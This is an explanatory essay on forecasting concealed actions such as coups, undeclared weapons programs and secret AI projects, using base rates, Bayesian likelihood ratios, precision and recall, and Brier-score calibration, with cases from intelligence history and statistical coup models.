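# Forecasting concealed actions: coups, secret AI projects and covert misuse

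## What counts as a specific warning, and how much evidence does it take?

A *concealed action* is an act whose planners try to keep others from learning of it before it succeeds. Forecasting one means estimating who will carry it out and when. Coups are the classic case, and other examples include undeclared nuclear programs, secret AI projects and the covert misuse of dangerous technology by skilled groups. In most forecasting, no one is trying to hide the answer. Voters will usually tell a pollster what they intend, but a colonel who plans to seize the presidential palace will mislead anyone who seems likely to ask. Intelligence services have worked on this problem for generations, and political scientists, forecasting crowds, betting markets and AI systems now produce such forecasts too.

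The statements "this country has a 2% yearly risk of a coup attempt" and "these officers will attempt a coup this week" concern the same danger but differ in almost everything else.

The 2% is a *base rate*: how often events of a kind occur in a class of comparable cases, here coup attempts per country per year. Anyone with a good list of past coups can work one out without ever meeting a colonel. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global register at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. That comes to about eleven coups or attempts a year worldwide. (The register can hold only the conspiracies that came to light, so even in retrospect nobody knows how many plots there were.)

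The statement about the officers is an *event-specific warning*, one that names the actor, the act and a time window narrow enough to act on. Unlike a 2% risk estimate, it identifies people a government could arrest. The time between the warning and the event is the *lead time*, which the government can use to make arrests or move a garrison.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services draw a similar line between *strategic* and *tactical* warning, although they disagree about where it runs. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, sorts warnings by content. Tactical warning aims to identify the incident, perpetrator, target, timing and method of a particular attack. Strategic warning concerns a change in the general level or character of a danger, and it comes before any indicator of a particular incident. Davis's main example is September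 11, 2001. On the public record, intelligence officers had said clearly and often in the preceding months that the likelihood of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was high and rising. Officials received that warning and believed it, but the attack was still a tactical surprise.

Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, sorts warnings by time instead in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*. She defines tactical warning as warning that an attack is under way or too close for anyone to call the forces back, and strategic warning as any warning that arrives early enough for decision-makers to respond. A report in March that a named brigade will advance on the capital on 20 April is therefore tactical warning for Davis but strategic warning for Grabo. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found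 little consensus on how to define warning and found that writers use these terms in contradictory ways.

Davis's division is more useful for concealed actions because it is based on what the forecaster knows. Strategic warning means knowing that a danger exists, and tactical warning means knowing that a particular attack is coming. An event-specific warning is tactical warning held to a strict standard, because it must include the actor, the act and the time window.

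A forecaster can correctly predict an attack without knowing when it will come. *Strategic Warning*, Grabo's 1972 article on the timing of attacks, describes how Japanese intelligence watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months. It correctly judged that they would attack the Japanese army in Manchuria and, by July, that they would be ready at any time after 1 August 1945. This forecast identified the actor, the act and the earliest date, but not a date by which the attack would come. The attack came around midnight on 8–9 August, and the army in Manchuria had no immediate warning.

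Statistical forecasters make much the same split. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, a forecasting project on leaders who gain or lose office by coup, revolt or other irregular means, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) separate whether a country is at risk from when an event will come. Slow-moving facts such as wealth and regime type help indicate whether a country is at risk. They remark that no sensible person expects a military coup in Sweden, while one in Egypt would surprise few people. To forecast timing, they use faster-changing signals, such as rising protest or open conflict inside the government.

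A strategic warning can also be true but make no impression. Clark's *On Warning*, an essay for CIA readers written after Khrushchev's fall, describes an analyst who protests that nobody should have been surprised by a coup because he had reported plotting "in Ruritania" weeks or months earlier. Clark rejects this excuse because the report had been lost among later papers, and a reader who no longer remembers a warning has not effectively received it. Warning of everything would give the analyst a technical defense, but he would lose most of his readers and leave the rest hysterical or apathetic.

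### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how new evidence changes a probability, is the standard tool for working out how much evidence it would take to get from the 2% to the officers. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 20%, for example, equals odds of 1 to 4. With odds, applying the rule takes a single multiplication.

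odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hidden act is under way than if it is not. It is written P(E | H) / P(E | not H), where E is the evidence and H is the hypothesis that the act is under way. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), by Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks alarming.

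*Illustration 1: a named week.* If a 2% yearly risk is spread evenly over 52 weeks, each week has a risk of about 0.04%, or odds of about 1 to 2,600. To reach even odds that the attempt will come in one particular week, the forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,600. A clue with a ratio of 10, which most analysts would be very glad to have, raises the probability to only about 0.4%. Two such independent clues raise it to 4%, three to 28% and four to 79%. If each clue is as weak as the border deployment, with a ratio of 2, the forecaster needs twelve to pass even odds.

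Most of that burden comes from specifying the week. A ratio of 49 would be enough for even odds on an attempt at some point in the year. If any of five factions in the army might act and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, naming the faction as well as the week raises the required ratio to about 13,000. Even odds are only a convenient threshold here, and how probable an act must be before anyone should respond depends on the downsides of responding.

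Suppose a sign appears in 80% of the weeks just before a coup attempt. For its likelihood ratio to be at least 2,600, it must appear in no more than about one in 3,250 other weeks, or roughly once in 62 years of watching the country. Rumors in the capital, canceled leave and a general's abrupt dismissal all occur far more often than that without a coup attempt, but a copy of the plotters' orders might be rare enough.

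Plotters also change their orders. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with a planned attack date. About 51% went ahead on schedule, about 44% were late and about 5% were early. These were wartime operations, not coups, and some of the delays may have been short, but the figures suggest that a spy who learns the true planned date has only about an even chance of naming the right day. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, gave the Dutch nearly every date Hitler set for attacking them in 1939 and 1940. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave the Dutch the correct final date a week in advance, but they did not alert their forces.

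### What clues have been worth in practice

Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes a 1967 CIA exercise that replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis to estimate the likelihood ratios of real evidence. The analysts compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would not. They set the starting odds for January 1962 at 1 to 10 in favor of the missiles, then rated the evidence from the following months one item at a time, counting several reports of the same event as one item to avoid double counting.

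The two sample ratings that Zlotnick reproduces are weak. Analysts rated signs of friction between Havana and Moscow at 1 to 1.2, which made missiles slightly less likely. A Cuban, Che Guevara according to one account, had reportedly said that in September Cuba would be "the buckle" in a belt of bases. The analysts rated this report at 1.5 to 1 in favor of missiles, but gave it a reliability of only 0.5. The simpler of the two corrections Zlotnick describes uses the reliability as an exponent, which lowers the rating to about 1.2 to 1 (1.5 to the power 0.5).

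By mid-September 1962 the calculated odds had moved from 10 to 1 against the missiles to 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. Nine months of evidence, from a collection effort that Zlotnick calls massive, had multiplied the odds by ten. That was enough to reach even odds because they had started at 1 to 10. Evidence of the same strength would have left the probability of the coup in a named week at 0.4%.

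Even the factor of ten is open to doubt, because the analysts of 1967 already knew the outcome. Their starting odds were also an assumption. Had they started at 1 to 100, the same evidence would have put the probability of missiles at about 9%. Zlotnick concedes that the starting odds will tend to dominate the result when there are few separate pieces of evidence, and he thinks this will happen more often than not in intelligence work. He suggests that the most an analyst could then report is how far the evidence has moved the odds, which might still have alerted policymakers in early October.

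People who combine evidence by intuition tend to reach less extreme odds than they would by multiplying their own likelihood ratios. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick reports, subjects read a scenario of mounting international tension and gave a likelihood ratio for each new event. When these ratios multiplied out to 19 to 1 in favor of war, the subjects' overall judgment was typically about 2 to 1.

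Another error, and perhaps a worse one for hidden plots, is to multiply the ratios for clues that aren't independent of each other under a given hypothesis. Zlotnick gives the example of a great power that bullies a small neighbor, masses troops on the border and then invades. The troop movements were weak evidence of invasion, although they look decisive in hindsight. The earlier threats and propaganda had already ruled out the idea that nothing was going on, and the remaining innocent explanation was heavy pressure short of invasion. A government applying heavy pressure also moves troops to the border, so the ratio for the troop movements was close to 1 to 1. An analyst who multiplied it in as a fresh clue would have misjudged the evidence. Similarly, in a coup forecast, four reports of restless officers may all come from one bad month in the barracks, and then they are worth little more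 than one report.

Two other problems on Zlotnick's list matter for anyone trying to predict the week in which a government will act. The first is that evidence goes out of date. Governments change their minds, so what one intended in January becomes a weaker guide to what it intends as February goes on. The second is that some evidence influences the act instead of reflecting it. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. Someone applying the rule mechanically would reason that such warnings are more likely when missiles are coming and would raise the odds, although Kennedy hoped his warning would lower them.

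### Precision and recall

So far the question has been about one country. A forecaster who watches the whole world and raises alarms needs two other measures. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of events the forecaster flagged.

*Illustration 2: a year of alarms.* Of 160 countries, 4 will see a coup attempt this year. A model flags the 32 countries it rates most at risk and catches 2.8 of the attempts on average, a recall of 70%. But its precision is only about 9% (2.8 out of 32), so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

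The model is still somewhat useful. A flagged country has three and a half times the average risk, and an unflagged one has less than half of it. The flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, because the model flags 70% of the countries with an attempt and about 19% of those without. Precision is low because countries without an attempt outnumber the others by 39 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold would remove some false alarms but also miss some real events.

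Accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, does not show whether a model can predict rare events. Beger and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox. In their monthly data, irregular changes of leader occur in 0.17% of cases, so a model that always predicts no change is right 99.8% of the time. Their own model was less accurate than that, even though it correctly predicted some of the changes.

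### Silence as evidence

Watchers often find no sign of a concealed act. Inspectors may find no equipment, or satellite photographs may show an empty field. Most activities leave a *signature*, an observable trace such as heat, power use, purchases or unusual troop movements. The absence of a signature is evidence against the act only to the extent that the watcher would have expected to see one if the act were happening.

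*Illustration 3: a search that finds nothing.* An investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret facility exists. A search that would find such a facility 60% of the time, and never gives a false positive, finds nothing. This result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so the probability falls to 4.3%. If the builders hid the facility so well that the search would find it only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 0.9 and the probability would fall only to 9.1%.

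The investigator sees the same result in both cases. An investigator who does not know that the concealment is good will report a probability of 4.3% when the correct figure is 9.1%, understating the danger by about half. Repeating the search does not fix this error. Three independent searches, each with a 60% chance of detection, would bring the probability below 1%, but if the first search misses a well-chosen hiding place, the others will miss it too.

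CIA analysts put numbers on missing evidence in 1969, when several US intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within the month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports how six senior analysts followed the question week by week, partly by stating a probability outright and partly by rating pieces of evidence. One analyst's list might include the fact that the Soviet Union had called up no reservists that week. If a call-up would normally precede an attack, its absence should lower the odds, and each analyst had to say by how much. This is the right procedure, but it depends entirely on the assumption that an attack would require a call-up and that the analysts would see it.

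Planners can undermine the assumption in two ways, which intelligence officers call *denial and deception*. Denial hides the true signs of an activity, and deception plants false ones. Grabo considers denial easier to handle. Analysts are used to press censorship and closed military zones, and can at least see that something is blocking their view. Victims of a good deception do not know they are being deceived, and may not work it out even afterwards. Simple ruses can be enough. Planners have described a deployment as an exercise, or offered to negotiate on the eve of the attack. Grabo also observes that nations rarely even try to hide their long-range aims, but often succeed in hiding the time, place and strength of an attack. Deception therefore mainly weakens tactical warning and leaves strategic warning largely intact.

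In the year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Grabo writes, US intelligence received about one report a month that an attack would come on a particular date. The report that named June got no more credence than the others, and she sees no reason why it should have. Reports that arrive every month whether or not an attack is coming have a likelihood ratio close to 1. She suspects that North Korean or Soviet services planted most of these reports, perhaps all, as false alarms, though she adds that nobody can know.

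The last days before an attack can be quieter than the weeks before them. Large, visible steps, such as moving divisions and stockpiling supplies, begin early, leaving smaller ones for the end, such as holding staff conferences, issuing ammunition and giving the final orders. Grabo found that analysts who expected the evidence to build steadily toward the attack mistook the lull for a sign that the attacker had changed its mind. In October 1950, shortly before US forces first met Chinese troops in Korea, the US warning committee judged it increasingly likely that China had decided against open intervention.

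### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the cases they give 10% will come true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, and this can easily happen when forecasting concealed actions.

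The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Grouping the forecasts by stated probability lets us split the score into three parts.

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group and the frequency observed in it. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, and it measures how well the forecaster separates dangerous cases from safe ones. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

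Return to the 160 countries with 4 attempts, where the base rate is 2.5%, and compare four invented forecasters.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% for every country | 0 | 0 | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
| 8.75% for the 32 flagged countries, 0.94% for the rest | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0244 | 0.0234 |
| 0% for every country | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.0244 | 0.0250 |
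| 100% for the 4 countries with attempts, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.0244 | 0.0244 | 0 |

For events as rare as coups, the Brier score is a poor guide to whether a forecaster can warn, unless one looks at resolution separately. The forecaster who gives every country a 2.5% chance of a coup is perfectly calibrated but has warned nobody, because no government can learn from that forecast that its risk is higher than its neighbors', or higher this week than usual. The model that flags 32 countries is much more informative, but its score is only 4% better. A forecast of 0% for every country scores barely worse than either.

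The *AUC-ROC* measures discrimination more directly. It is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Stating the base rate for every case scores exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. The flagging model scores about 0.76, which is respectable, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The AUC does not account for how rare the event is, so it cannot replace precision.

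Testing any of this on real plots takes a long time. In the Sino-Soviet exercise, the six analysts began with probabilities between 20% and 85% for an attack during September 1969, and no attack came. Fisk found that for five of the six, the probabilities calculated from rated evidence had stayed below the ones they stated directly, and he notes that an official would in retrospect have preferred the lower series. But a lower forecast always scores better when the event doesn't happen, so a constant forecast of 1% would have beaten all six analysts by both methods. Fisk would not say categorically that rating the evidence produces better forecasts, and valued it mainly as a record of which evidence each analyst had given weight to. Zlotnick pointed out that next week usually resembles this week, so a test on current events must run for a very long time before it includes enough surprises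 to judge anyone by.

Clark points out that a successful warning can also count as a false alarm, because it may lead someone to prevent the predicted event. A plot's enemies are most likely to stop it if it leaks, so some well-founded coup reports will look unfounded afterwards. Low measured precision is therefore partly a result of people acting on warnings, though nobody can say how large a part without knowing which plots were real.

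### Three families of cases

The cases in which these measures matter fall into three families, each difficult to forecast for a different reason. *Power grabs*, of which coups are the best documented, have decades of records and therefore usable base rates. The act may be over in a night, however, so predicting the week it will happen is the part of the forecast that takes the most evidence. *Hidden projects*, such as an undeclared nuclear weapons program or a secret effort to train a powerful AI system, go on for months or years. The forecaster mostly wants to know whether one already exists, and judging that depends on the signatures it would leave and on how strongly a search that finds nothing counts against it. *Covert misuse* is the use of a technology for harm by a skilled group that hides its intent. There are few past cases and many possible perpetrators, and the preparations can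 look like ordinary work, so both the base rate and the likelihood ratio are in doubt.

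## Does secrecy set a limit that no forecaster can pass?

Forecasters rarely have evidence strong enough to predict the week of a coup. Some scholars argue that certain surprises are unavoidable however much evidence a forecaster collects. Their arguments do not all apply to the same forecasters. One might apply to a statistician who works from public facts, such as a country's wealth and its past coups, but not to a spy who attends the plotters' meetings.

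### The error-term argument

The most general argument comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational governments ever fight. War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee its result would both gain by agreeing to that result in advance. Their bargain can account for anything they both know, such as the size of their armies. It is more likely to fail over private information, such as how much loss each would accept before giving in, because each has reason to bluff about it.

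Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if an observable fact showed which disputes would end in war, governments would see it too and adjust their offers, and the fact would stop predicting war. Whether a dispute ended in war would then depend only on things the governments could not foresee. Gartzke therefore places the outbreak of war in the error term, the part of a statistical model that holds whatever the variables cannot explain. He expects researchers to become good at identifying states that might fight, but to do little better than chance at predicting which crises will turn into wars.

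*Illustration 4: a demand for money.* Two states must divide $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, so fighting is worth $50 to each, minus its own costs. Both know that war would cost state A $20. State B's cost is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $50, and only B knows it. A names the share it wants, and B either accepts the rest or fights. A higher demand brings A more money if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. A's best demand is $65. That leaves B $35, so B fights if war would cost it less than $15, which gives a 30% chance of war.

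Gartzke originally calculated a 50% chance of war for this kind of example. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) corrected that figure in *Testing War in the Error Term*. A government that may have to fight demands less because of its own costs, so the chance of war depends on those costs and on the spread of B's possible costs. If B's cost could be no higher than $20, A would demand only $50 and there would be no war. Researchers can rarely measure such costs, so they do not know what rate of war would confirm the theory. Gartzke's main point still holds, because A cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces.

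A clerk in B's treasury could tell, though. If she knows that war would cost B $10, she knows that a demand of $65 means war. Gartzke concedes that researchers with such private information might be able to predict conflict. But if the clerk passes the figure to A, A will ask for slightly less than $60 and the war will not happen.

The argument applies only partly to coups. A ruler bargains with his officers through pay, promotions and budgets, and may face a coup if he offers too little. But state A knows who its opponent is, whereas a ruler may not even know that he is bargaining, because an officer who states his terms for staying loyal risks arrest. A secret source therefore has even more to reveal about a coup.

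Officers may also attempt a coup when neither side has misjudged the other. A president can promise an unhappy general a safe retirement, then break the promise once the general has given up his troops. Gartzke thinks such *commitment problems* rarely cause wars between states but says they seem more prominent in civil wars, and coups are probably closer to civil wars in this respect. Beger and colleagues describe a theory by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which a dictator gradually takes power from the elites around him. The elites see his moves imperfectly, and they become more willing to risk a coup as the threat to them grows. Outsiders may also be able to see some of that shift in power.

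Gartzke also assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average. If a ruler habitually overrates his own popularity, an outsider who judges it more accurately could make better forecasts than he does.

Public facts can still narrow the list of likely cases. Going into 2016, a forecast by Andreas Beger and Michael Ward ranked Turkey 11th in the world for risk of a failed coup (Small Wars Journal, 2025). That July, Turkish officers tried to seize power and failed. The ranking identified a good candidate, as Gartzke would expect, but a yearly forecast could not have shown that the attempt would come in July.

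### Rulers respond to the same risk factors

*Coup-proofing* is what rulers do to make a coup less likely to happen or succeed, such as paying officers well, moving commanders around or setting up a separate presidential guard. It affects forecasts because rulers can see many of the same dangers as the forecaster. Beger and colleagues cite the political scientist Hein Goemans's finding that leaders who lose a foreign war are more likely to lose office irregularly. Leaders know this and act to protect themselves.

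Suppose that defeat would raise the yearly risk of a coup from 2% to 8% if the ruler did nothing, but defeated rulers bring it down to 4% by raising army pay and moving the most dangerous generals abroad. A statistician comparing the records would find that defeat doubles the risk, although it would have quadrupled it without these precautions. If the precautions brought the risk back to 2%, defeat would appear to have no effect.

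Rulers have good reasons to stop short of that. Precautions cost money, and an army whose commanders change every few months fights badly. Some rulers also underestimate the danger or cannot afford to respond. Coup-proofing therefore weakens the link between known risk factors and coups but doesn't remove it, so Goemans could still find the effect of defeat.

Secrecy also makes some clues ambiguous. A purge of the general staff may remove the plotters, or it may persuade the remaining officers to attempt a coup before they are purged too. A forecaster who reads about the purge in the newspaper may not know whether to raise or lower the odds of a coup.

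### Revolutions that surprised the revolutionaries

In the cases so far, somebody had the information the forecaster lacked, but the economist Timur Kuran describes cases in which nobody had it. In early 1917, weeks before revolution came to Russia, Lenin told listeners in Switzerland that he and others of his age would not live to see it. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. A spy in Ayatollah Khomeini's household would have brought back much the same forecast, because in the spring of 1978 Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest.

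Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains such surprises by *preference falsification*, which means publicly claiming a political view one does not hold. In his model, people choose what to say in public by considering both reputation, the rewards and punishments they get from others, and integrity, the discomfort of lying about their real view. Others reward support for whichever side has more open supporters, so as the opposition grows, people have more reason to join it. Each person has a point at which they will switch.

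*Illustration 5: ten citizens.* Ten people privately dislike their government, but most will protest only after others have. The first will protest alone. The second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. On the first day, only the first person protests. The next day a policeman insults the second person, who now needs only one other. She joins the first protester, which brings out the third, then the fourth, until all ten are protesting. A pollster who had interviewed everyone except the second person could not have predicted whether one person would protest or all ten.

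After a revolution, everyone can see how much people hated the government, and the outcome looks inevitable. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, similarly argues from evidence on the Iranian Revolution that people acted largely on guesses about what others would do, and that those guesses could change quickly in ways neither participants nor observers could predict. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to persuade the public that opposition is widespread. The model has one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behavior, in which a revolution may happen and another in which it never does. A forecaster who knew only a country's structural conditions therefore could not tell which pattern its people would follow.

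Kuran (1995) concluded in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that such surprises will keep happening. His case studies cannot show that all revolutions are surprises, because in 1989 he had deliberately chosen only revolutions that nobody anticipated. He also accepted that a citizen could in principle discover hidden discontent by polling others for their private views. Few citizens would do so, since polls are expensive and most of the benefit goes to other people, but an intelligence service has a bigger budget. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer experiments based on Kuran's theory to look for conditions that make sudden collapses more or less likely. If researchers can find those conditions in real countries, they can at least estimate the odds of a collapse.

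The main limitation in applying Kuran's work to coups is that his definition of a revolution excludes coups that merely replace one set of leaders with another without popular participation. A colonel who has already set a date for a coup is not waiting to see how many people protest. Preference falsification affects him differently, because he does not know how many of his fellow officers would really fight for the president.

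### The first hours of a coup

Singh studies that uncertainty in *Seizing power*, drawing on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war.

Suppose a colonel who prefers the government scores 2 points if everyone, including him, stays loyal, 1 point if everyone joins the coup, and nothing if he and the others choose different sides. He will join once he thinks the chance that the others are joining is above two in three. For a colonel who favors the plotters, the 2 and the 1 are swapped, so he will join once he thinks that chance is above one in three. Their politics still matter a little, but a convincing rumor can matter more. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military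 Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh explained that plotters seize the broadcasters and announce that they have already won. If unit commanders believe the announcement, they support the coup and the claim comes true. Governments can use the same method. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had the stronger forces, but Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had no support. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off the attack on parliament.

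If outcomes depend on a few hours of rumor, nobody can be sure weeks ahead who will win. Critics of Singh have pointed to cases where the outcome depended on things an observer could have known beforehand. Orbach notes that in July 1944 both the German plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler was alive, so once he survived the bomb, no announcement of universal support could sound credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. Singh himself found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, so knowing the plotters'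 ranks helps a forecaster.

All this concerns whether a coup will succeed, but a forecaster giving a warning only has to predict that someone will try. The chance of success can still affect whether there is an attempt, because plotters who expect to fail may not start. Orbach describes a secret society of mid-ranking Japanese officers that twice dropped its plans around 1930, when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. A spy who accurately reported either plan would have warned of a coup that never happened.

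### Signals, noise and inevitable failures

Intelligence historians usually start from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She borrowed two terms from communications engineering, *signal* for a clue that points to a particular danger and *noise* for the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. Before the attack of December 1941, US codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. One of these, sent in September, asked the consulate in Honolulu to report on ships in Pearl Harbor by area. Tokyo was also asking about ships at other ports, so the request stood out less then than it does now. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans failed to anticipate the attack more because they had so much irrelevant evidence than because they lacked relevant evidence.

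The Honolulu message had a modest likelihood ratio before the attack and seems to have a huge one afterwards, because hindsight removes the innocent explanations. Noise makes a forecast difficult but sets no fixed limit on its accuracy, since a copy of the Japanese fleet's orders would have stood out however much noise there was.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Important evidence is usually ambiguous, so analysts must interpret it through their expectations, which mislead them when an opponent does something unusual. Reforms tend to exchange one error for another. If a service warns more readily to avoid missing attacks, for example, officials will stop listening. Betts also thought that the leaders who received the intelligence were more often to blame for the worst failures than the people who collected it.

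These are strong reasons to expect that any service will sometimes fail, but they do not show that any particular failure was unavoidable. Similarly, a doctor who is bound to misdiagnose some patients can still diagnose the next one correctly.

### The warnings missing from the record

Much of the pessimism about forecasting comes from studying attacks that took place. This creates a *selection effect*, a bias that arises when a case's inclusion in a study depends on the thing being studied.

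In a hypothetical set of 100 coup plots, 60 leak and the government stops them. The other 40 stay secret and go ahead. A historian who studies only the executed coups finds no warning in any of them. She may conclude that nobody can see coups coming, although the government had warning of 60% of the plots.

Real governments ignore some of the warnings they get. If they stop only 45 of the 60 leaky plots, 55 coups go ahead, 15 of them after a warning. The historian now finds warnings before 27% of coups, which is still less than half the true rate. In general, if a share *w* of plots produces a warning and governments stop a share *s* of those, the share of executed coups with a warning is

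*w*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ws*)

The better governments are at acting on warnings, the worse the warnings will look in a history of coups.

The obvious remedy is to count foiled plots too, but this is hard to do well. The Cline Center's register lists 281 conspiracies and 880 coups and attempted coups, so conspiracies make up about 24% of the entries. That share doesn't measure how many plots governments stop, because some plots never come to light and governments sometimes invent others as an excuse to arrest their rivals.

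The conspirators behind the 40 plots that go ahead are probably better at keeping secrets than those behind the 60 that fail, because the careless ones have already been caught. A service that catches 60% of plots should therefore not expect its next improvement to catch 60% of the rest.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Clark's observation that a successful warning can look like a false alarm is known as the *warning paradox*, and it distorts the record even more than the selection effect does. Suppose the service that caught all 60 leaky plots also issued warnings about 30 baseless rumors. Of its 90 warnings, 60 were right, a precision of 67%. If someone scores the warnings against a list of executed coups, all 90 count as false alarms.

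A scorer can correct some of this by checking foiled plots for physical evidence, such as written orders or hidden weapons. A confession from a frightened government's prison is much weaker evidence. Forecasters can also make their warnings conditional. For example, a prediction that officers will attempt a coup by Friday unless the government disarms a certain brigade is scored only if the brigade keeps its weapons. Forecasters can instead seal the forecast until the date has passed, which gives a clean score but means the forecast can't help protect anyone.

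*Illustration 7: an announced risk.* A group of plotters has a 60% chance of attempting a coup this month if the government does nothing. The government arrests suspects whenever a trusted forecaster announces a risk of 30% or more, and the arrests cut the chance to 5%. No probability she announces can be correct, because any figure of 30% or more lowers the risk to 5% and any smaller figure leaves it at 60%.

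The problem arises because the government's response is all or nothing. If it took precautions in proportion to the announced risk, so that the true risk was 60% multiplied by one minus the announced figure, she could announce 37.5% and be right. But arrests tend to be all or nothing, so the first version may be more realistic. That version strictly limits only what a forecaster can announce and still be right, since she knows exactly what will happen after each announcement.

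### What an inside source would still miss

The error-term and coup-proofing arguments limit forecasts made from public data. The error-term argument would not apply to a source who could read every message the plotters send each other, because it concerns what the ruler and the public can see. Coup-proofing would hardly hinder her either, because she could read how the plotters plan to get around it. If someone believed her, noise would also be less of a problem than it was for the analysts of 1941.

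She still could not say whether the coup will succeed, because that depends partly on officers outside the plot who have not yet had to choose a side. If the plan relies on a mass uprising, she may not even be able to say whether the uprising will start, since Lenin and Khomeini could not have predicted whether theirs would.

Her other difficulty is lead time. Suppose a general decides in June to strike in August. From June onwards the source has a plan to report, although the general may still postpone it or lose his nerve. In March he was angry but had no plan, and most angry generals never attempt a coup. The best forecast in March would have been a base rate adjusted for his anger, because even the general did not yet know what he would do. None of the arguments rules out warning of an attempt once a plan exists, but the warning depends on a source close enough to hear of the plan. A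 lone assassin can keep a plan secret by telling nobody, whereas a general who wants to take the capital needs accomplices, any of whom may reveal it.

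## How well do statistical models predict coups?

A forecaster with no source among the plotters can still study past coups and look for countries that resemble those where coups happened. Political scientists have done this with statistics since the 1970s, and their models now rank countries by coup risk fairly well. But most of the top-ranked countries have no coup attempt in a given year.

### How a coup model is built

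Statistical models of coups are built from a table in which each row is usually a *country-year*, such as Thailand in 2014, or a *country-month*. Each row has a 1 if a coup attempt took place and a 0 if none did. Country-years from 1960 to 2016 make about 9,500 rows, according to Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*, which explains how Andreas Beger and Michael Ward made their forecasts for 2017.

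Beger and Ward used the list of coups maintained by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Powell and Thyne include any illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive, and they call it successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. A plot that the police break up at the planning stage is not counted, so a model built on this list predicts open attempts, not plotting. The list also leaves out the *self-coup*, in which a leader already in office seizes or keeps power illegally. Some entries are debatable. Powell and Thyne count the overthrow of Ukraine's president in 2014 as a coup, although Predictive Heuristics describes it as closer to a revolution.

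The other columns hold the predictors, which for Beger and Ward include national income, economic growth, infant mortality, regime type, how long the leader has ruled, how the leader came to power, and the number of coup attempts in the past ten years. Most values come from the year before, so the model uses only what a forecaster could have known. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by master's students at the London School of Economics (LSE), covers 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. Its strongest predictor by far was the armed forces' existing influence in government. Countries that had had a coup in the past five years faced a risk about 10 percentage points higher, while economic growth and inflation predicted little on their own.

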